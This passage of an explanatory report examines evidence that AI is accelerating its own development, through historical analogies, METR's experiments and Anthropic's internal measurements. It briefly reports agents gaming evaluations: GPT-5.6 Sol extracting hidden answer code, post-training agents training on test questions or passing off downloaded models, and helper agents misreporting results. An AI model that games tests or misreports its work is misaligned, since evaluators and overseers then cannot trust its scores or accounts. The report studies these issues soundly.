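The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, places the whole shift between 1880 and 1930, and finds that energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment. To get that output, owners had to redesign or replace factories that still worked, and many waited until the old ones wore out.

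### Whether AI workers would spread faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) to argue that AI would take decades to transform the economy. The latest version of their argument, written with Rishi Bommasani, is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). The three call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on what AI can do.

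They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with answers that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. This could slow adoption even if AI's average performance is excellent. A company can test code before using it, but may need years to find out whether a change of strategy was wise.

80,000 Hours replies that digital workers could fill existing jobs and so spread much faster than earlier technologies. An AI worker could use the same email and software as the person it replaced, learn the company's procedures in minutes and help to redesign them, whereas an electric motor couldn't help to plan a better factory layout. New companies could also start with AI workers and take customers from slower rivals.

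The reply is strong for work done entirely on computers. But replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor was also a drop-in replacement, and it brought the smallest gains from electrification. If most of the benefit of AI comes from reorganising companies, someone still has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, which jobs to end and what customers will accept. AI can draft reorganisation plans quickly, but managers, regulators and courts may take much longer to agree to them.

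Diffusion also matters less for some of the loops that worry forecasters most. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them, and criminals don't need a regulator's permission to use AI. This is another reason the dangers of AI may arrive before most of its benefits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

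### Stagnant wages in industrial Britain

Even after a new technology spreads, workers may wait a long time to benefit. The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Real wages began to keep pace with productivity only around the middle of the century.

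In Allen's account, new machines raised the demand for capital, so more income went to its owners. They saved much of it and invested in more factories, and once there was enough equipment, wages rose too. Korinek and Suh's model has a similar race between automation and investment. Other historians put more weight on population growth and the wars with France, and Gregory Clark's estimates show wages rising earlier and faster than Allen's do.

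The pause also had political effects. Textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines between 1811 and 1816, and in 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Few workers could vote at the time, and Parliament didn't pass the first effective law limiting children's hours in textile factories until 1833, 21 years after it had acted to protect the machines.

British wages recovered after 1840 because the new factories still needed workers, so the recovery is weak evidence about what would happen if AI and robots could do every job. The earlier stagnation is more relevant because it happened even though machines could do only a small part of the work.

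### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. They had underestimated how a rival would react to the American lead. The Soviet Union ran a crash programme and used spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. Its first bomb was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

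The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. In June 1948, while only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union began a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. The United States had about 50 bombs at the time, but it supplied the city by air instead of using them.

President Truman responded to the loss of the American nuclear monopoly by ordering work on a far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The United States tested one in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955, so the second American lead lasted three years.

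The nuclear case is better evidence about how rivals react, and how badly a leader can misjudge the time it has, than about how long a lead in AI will last. An atomic bomb doesn't earn money or help to design the next bomb, so the American lead had no economic loop like the one in Sytsma's model to widen it. However, stealing a model may be easier than building a bomb from stolen plans, because a thief can copy the files exactly, and this could shorten a lead in AI.

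### One history and several possible futures

Roodman's odds of 1 in 10^69 hold only if his model is right, and its errors in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries suggest that it is not quite right. No one can rerun history to see how often growth takes off. In his comment on Garfinkel's work, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes and that these may all be in the past, but he notes that even a little confidence in the accelerating model makes extreme outcomes much more likely than a conventional forecast implies. A forecaster who gives Roodman's model a weight of 10% and steady growth the other 90% should put the chance of an explosion by 2047 at about 5%. That figure depends almost entirely on the 10% weight, which the historical data do little to determine.

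History is better evidence about individual links in a feedback loop than about the whole loop. Population growth stopped accelerating when richer parents chose to have fewer children, and electricity raised productivity only after owners rebuilt their factories. For AI, the corresponding questions are whether spending on chips leads to more research and how long organisations take to change. Researchers can start measuring both now.

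## Experiments on whether AI can do AI research

The research loop works only if better AI gets more research done. The most direct test is to give people similar tasks with and without AI and compare how long they take. METR ran this test on programming tasks in 2025, and programming is a large part of AI research.

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, it randomly decided whether they could use AI. The programmers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

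In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, more than 800 tasks, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

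The later results, taken at face value, are compatible with AI saving no time. But METR thinks they understate the benefit, because the people who expected most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

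Suppose a programmer has one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, and nine others that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI. AI cuts the total from 110 hours to 83, a saving of about 25%. If the programmer leaves the first task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put more people off. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long each task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a re-analysis of the data, finds speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context, according to an automated summary. METR treats the data as very weak evidence about the size of the effect and is redesigning the study. One option is to give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop people from withholding tasks but would be less like their real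 work.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, avoids this problem because the AI works alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors first do most of the tasks. METR then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

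A model with a two-hour horizon can't do half of everything that people do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The older doubling time of about seven months comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure. Estimates of the faster growth since then depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days (roughly tenfold growth a year) to 89 days (roughly seventeenfold).

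Even the enlarged task set soon became too easy. In February 2026, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Understanding AI reports that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

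If the horizon kept doubling every three months, it would have reached about 100 hours by November. Having two experts do each of 50 tasks of that length would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

Cheating also makes measurement harder. In June, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, chosen for their relevance to AI research.

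In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse when a task needed judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful.

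Real research also seems harder than the benchmark. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Naam uses such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. The comparison is inexact because METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, so a task that takes them a day might take an OpenAI employee a few hours. But METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, and METR has found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

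### Research tasks with a clear score

In many AI research problems, a program can score each attempt. One is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench* (March 2026), an AI agent gets a small model, a target test and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agent has to find data and choose a training method to raise the model's score. The full benchmark pairs four models with seven tests, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health.

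The best agent averaged 23.2%, while the versions post-trained by the models' developers averaged 51.1%. The developers had far more time and computing power, but they had to make a model that was good at many things, whereas the agents could train for one test at a time. On a test of using software tools, one agent scored 89%, beating the developers' version. Agents sometimes cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own.

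Later systems have improved on the March results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several that give agents a more structured workflow, such as separate steps for planning, preparing data and checking results. *TrainExplorer* (2026) notes that one such system builds in human expertise about training, so its gains don't come from the AI's research ability alone. RSI-Dojo instead generates large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train the model itself to do post-training.

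METR has also compared the cost of progress by people and by AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates, very roughly, that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve an already fast version. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%, which by that estimate would have cost about $3,750 in human work. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and two older models made no real progress.

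The best models were cheaper than people for small budgets. METR calls the point where the costs are equal the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such experiments, lists a larger and more successful search by the company Prime Intellect. Its agents searched many training setups for the same contest and beat the contest's human baseline.

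They also list an automated safety researcher that Wen and colleagues described in April 2026. Several AI agents worked in parallel on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Researchers use this problem as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The agents' solutions beat human ones in a limited comparison. The agents could score every attempt by the strong model's performance, so they could try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. They didn't have to decide whether the problem was worth solving, or whether a good score meant the method was safe to use on a more capable model.

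*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* quotes results from MirrorCode, a test of whether AI can rebuild existing software that Epoch AI released in April. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit by itself, a task Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks. This is strong evidence about long programming tasks, but AI research often starts without a finished product to copy.

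### Two papers that the reviewers rejected

AI has already written papers that passed peer review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold for a 2025 workshop. But acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each paper has an independent 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one success.

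Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call "shadow evaluations". They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was how to control a language model's personality traits, and the other was how to detect when a model's input data no longer resemble its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and further credit for experiments. The human researchers graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers. On a scale of 1 to 6, the papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

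The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the researchers' own.

The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The first had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second dropped six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

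AI reviewers criticised both agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. According to R&D World, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their credit, and one declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline.

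Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid results or faked better ones. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the original model or its software had caused the failures. The new agent improved on the first by finding data with a real change in it instead of an artificial one, but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also spent all its credit in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

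### Why the results differ

A clear score makes up for an agent's poor judgement, because the agent can test a thousand ideas and keep the best. Without a score, it has to judge whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too small. Kirgis and colleagues saw this difficulty when they asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around their agents. It made broad changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

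Developers can also use scores to train AI, which helps explain why AI has improved faster at coding than at choosing research directions. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could train AI on their verdicts too, and it might soon get better at choosing directions. The shadow evaluations can't show whether AI reviewers are that reliable, because both papers were bad. The reviewers may have recognised that, or they may reject almost everything.

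Two papers are also a very small sample. An agent with a 30% success rate, the collaborators' median forecast, would fail twice in a row about half the time. The low scores are more informative than the two failures alone, because neither paper came close to acceptance. But the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this.

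AI companies can spend much more than these experiments did. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, almost as much as the credit each agent received for six days. A bigger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of credit, but it would probably have done little for the two Claude agents, which left more than half of theirs unspent.

Companies can also benefit from AI that would fail these tests, because their researchers can supply the judgement. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled while people still direct its research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

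Some of these results are out of date. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR thinks programmers like those in its trial were probably faster with AI by early 2026. Later systems have beaten the first PostTrainBench scores, and Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is no longer close to the limit of what models can do.

The shadow evaluations used models from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat them with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. However, Anthropic limits what Fable 5 can do in advanced AI research, so outside tests of the public version may underestimate the capabilities available to the company's own researchers.

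## Measurements from inside the AI companies

Outside experiments may miss much of what AI contributes to research inside AI companies. The companies' own data could fill this gap, but observers interpret them differently. Newman, Khan and colleagues explain in *When AI Builds AI* that some take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

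Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three claims: that AI helps researchers with their work, that it has raised the pace of progress once, say by doubling it, and that each rise in the pace causes a larger one, which runaway progress requires. A company can have strong evidence that AI helps its staff but no evidence that its models are improving faster.

### What AI does at Anthropic and OpenAI

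The evidence that AI helps with AI development is strong. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

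Anthropic also tested its models' judgement. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the models may still have worse judgement than its researchers overall. The improvement between models is more informative, unless the judge prefers the style of newer Claude models.

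OpenAI's figures on its agents' success rate and its researchers' spending on AI, described earlier, similarly measure what AI can do and how much people use it, but not how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added on average eight times as much code per day as they had before AI agents. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the increase in code means for research.

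Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that it took up half of researchers' time before AI, and that AI gives no help with the other half, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, which growth economists also use, this gives

Research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

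The answer hardly depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work, because researchers also change how they spend their time. If it is a poor substitute, they might cut coding to 17% of their time. To produce eight times as much code, they must then be coding 23 times as fast, and they have much more time for everything else, so research output rises by a factor of 2.75. If it is a good substitute, they might spend 83% of their time coding, at about five times the old speed, and research output rises by a factor of 2.91.

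The quality of the code matters more. AI often writes longer code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. Correcting for this reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold. AI probably also speeds up work on unimportant code more than work on code where mistakes have serious consequences. With both corrections, he estimates that researchers are 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive.

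Research also needs computing power, so a company's overall progress speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of overall progress is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. By this formula, if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa reads too much into a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.5-fold. The table applies Kwa's formulas to all three cases.

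| Assumption about the new code | Real increase in code | Output per researcher | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Code is longer, and AI helps less with critical parts | 4.4 times | 1.8–2.1 times | 1.4–1.5 times |
| Rush's example | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

All these figures may be too low, because they leave out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, researchers in the top row would be 3.2 times as productive. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of coding agents is a factor of about 2.5.

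### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

Employees give much higher figures. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median gain of 2x, according to a comment in the forum thread *wunan's shortform*. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much. By October, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12x, which The Indian Express reports was double the figure from a few months before.

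METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and employees put little effort into them (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). People are also poor judges of their own speed. The programmers in METR's early-2025 trial thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions.

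Employees may also count work they would never have done without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic probably would not have spent four years of an engineer's time on this, so the fixes were worth much less to the company than four years of its most important work.

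Even an accurate answer would be a poor guide to overall progress, because forecasters disagree about how much faster researchers have to work to double its pace. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that researchers would have to work about 5 times as fast. He understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8 times, while a statement by Anthropic implied about 40. The next table shows how much a true twelvefold gain in researchers' speed would accelerate progress under each estimate, assuming the effect follows the same kind of formula as Kwa's.

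| Gain per researcher needed to double overall progress | Overall progress with a twelvefold gain |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times (the formula Kwa uses) | 3.9 times as fast |
| 5 times (Greenblatt's guess) | 2.9 times as fast |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 2.3 times as fast |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.6 times as fast |

The rise from 2 to 12 in the answers may be more informative than any single answer, if people exaggerate by a similar factor each time. But the surveys didn't all cover the same groups of employees, so the trend is uncertain too.

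### METR's measurement of the pace

METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

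The main evidence in the public version is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined test score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of tests and some models left out. Almost all of these analyses gave a figure of around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours.

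METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it covers Anthropic's progress as a whole, not just the trend in test scores.

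The result depends partly on three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

Ord thinks the jump at Mythos explains much of the acceleration. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Suppose a score normally rises by 10 points a year, and one year a larger training run adds another 9. The score rises by 19 points that year, as if progress had almost doubled, but by only 10 the next. When Ord allows for such a jump, the acceleration falls to 1.4. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two* adds that Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller class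 of model than Mythos, stayed on the earlier trend.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the finding more seriously. It is also confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders have little evidence to check either statement. But Ord's figure is within METR's range, so the dispute is more about the size of the acceleration than about whether it happened.

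Anthropic's progress also looks less unusual when METR compares it with other companies' progress instead of Anthropic's own past progress. Anthropic may have been catching up, or it may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. If its earlier progress was unusually slow, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced by it after checking it against public data.

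The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. But test scores can miss important progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that mathematics scores have not been improving much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, which is within the range from Kwa's formulas. This agreement is only mildly reassuring because both estimates come from METR staff and involve a lot of judgement.

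The timing is part of the case that AI contributed to the acceleration, which began in about October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts they could have kept it going for a year. Employees told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant. One researcher had seen promising directions emerge because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

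AI probably can't explain a sudden doubling of the pace in October 2025. In the last quarter of that year, Anthropic's engineers were producing only 2.5 times as much code as before AI agents, which under Kwa's formulas makes overall progress just 1.3 times as fast. METR agrees that other causes were important at first. If AI's contribution then grew, either the other causes faded or the pace kept rising in 2026.

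New training methods can also change the pace of progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were improving about two to three times as fast as earlier types on three of four measures, with no acceleration on the fourth. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, too early to explain a change in October 2025, but another new training method could have had a similar effect.

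Readers have to take METR's 80% figure largely on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind this figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence, and METR reports that its own team still disagreed after seeing it.

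METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, and they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This newer arrangement may make later findings easier to check.

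Anthropic had reasons both to play up and to play down how much AI was accelerating its progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan that Anthropic presented to investors. But the company had also promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubled its rate of progress. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR analysed the company's private figures and got 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed the twofold threshold.

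### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its internal index of AI capabilities, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to computing power and organisational investment.

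AI was therefore writing most of the code at both companies, but only Anthropic measured a clear acceleration. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or the two indexes may measure different things. In an interview reported by The News International in late November, DeepMind leader Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in recent gains. This might reflect a real change at DeepMind since October, or a looser use of the term.

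### Whether each rise causes a larger one

METR's main result compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. The result could reflect a single doubling or a pace that is still climbing. A climbing pace would level off at about three times the old one if each further rise were half the size of the last, but it would climb ever faster if each rise were larger than the last. There isn't enough data yet to tell which of these paths progress is following.

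Some signs suggest that the pace is still rising. In April, Anthropic described AI's effect as "well short" of doubling its progress. By September, it estimated an overall acceleration of at least 1.5 times, and later figures were 1.7 and 1.9. METR also saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further. According to Rodriguez, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none in early 2026 to about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

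However, these estimates are too uncertain to establish a trend. They would also tend to rise even if the pace had changed only once, because each new model would make the change easier to see. If anything, code output suggests that the effect may be weakening. Output more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, from 2.5 to 5.8 times the old level, but grew by only about 40% in the second, to 8 times. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview in the first quarter, which may explain the larger gain.

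Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, calculates that if the trend in Anthropic's automation figures continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last parts of research are no harder to automate than the first. They may be harder, since Anthropic says its researchers are still better than Claude at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. But the company also argues that most progress comes from many small improvements, so AI could speed it up a lot even if people kept choosing the direction.

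METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would seriously limit progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Even without a bottleneck, the feedback loop could fade if each new model adds less to research than the last.

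## Data on science, investment, productivity and jobs

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effects should eventually appear outside the AI companies. They are easiest to see in mathematics and investment, and much harder to see in productivity or jobs.

### Quick proofs and slow trials

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

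A computer can check each attempt in mathematics or coding immediately, but medical results can take much longer to check. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. To learn which cancers each method had missed, the researchers had to wait to see which women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening, and better AI can't shorten that wait.

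Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. If AI cuts the design work to a day, the total time falls only from ten years to about eight. AI could help more by picking better candidates. If one drug in ten passes its trials today and AI raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs, though each still takes eight years to test.

Even the mathematical results may do little for the economy at first. Many mathematicians already assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true and built on it, so the proof secures their work but gives engineers few new tools. Another result looks more practical. Four days after Alpöge's proof, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and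 Not 2* (2026). The schoolbook method takes about n^3. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, and for matrices with 10,000 rows the two formulas differ by a factor of 1,000.

But the formulas show only how the work grows with the size of the matrix. Earlier record-breaking methods had so much overhead that they were slower than ordinary ones on any matrix a real computer could hold. If the new method has the same flaw, it won't make AI cheaper to train.

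The proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can find very hard ideas when it can check them quickly, but we can infer little from them about how soon other fields will speed up.

AI may also speed up scientists' work without broadening science. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites a study by Hao and colleagues which found that scientists who adopted AI published more papers, but the number of topics that scientists studied fell.

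### From revenue to chips and back

In spring 2026, the feedback loop between AI revenue, chips and better models seemed to be speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year, and Anthropic's revenue had tripled in three months.

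The cost of renting an AI chip normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months. Todd thinks this may be a sign that AI work was becoming more valuable. Higher prices encourage companies to build more data centres, but they also mean that each dollar of revenue buys less computing power, which slows the feedback loop.

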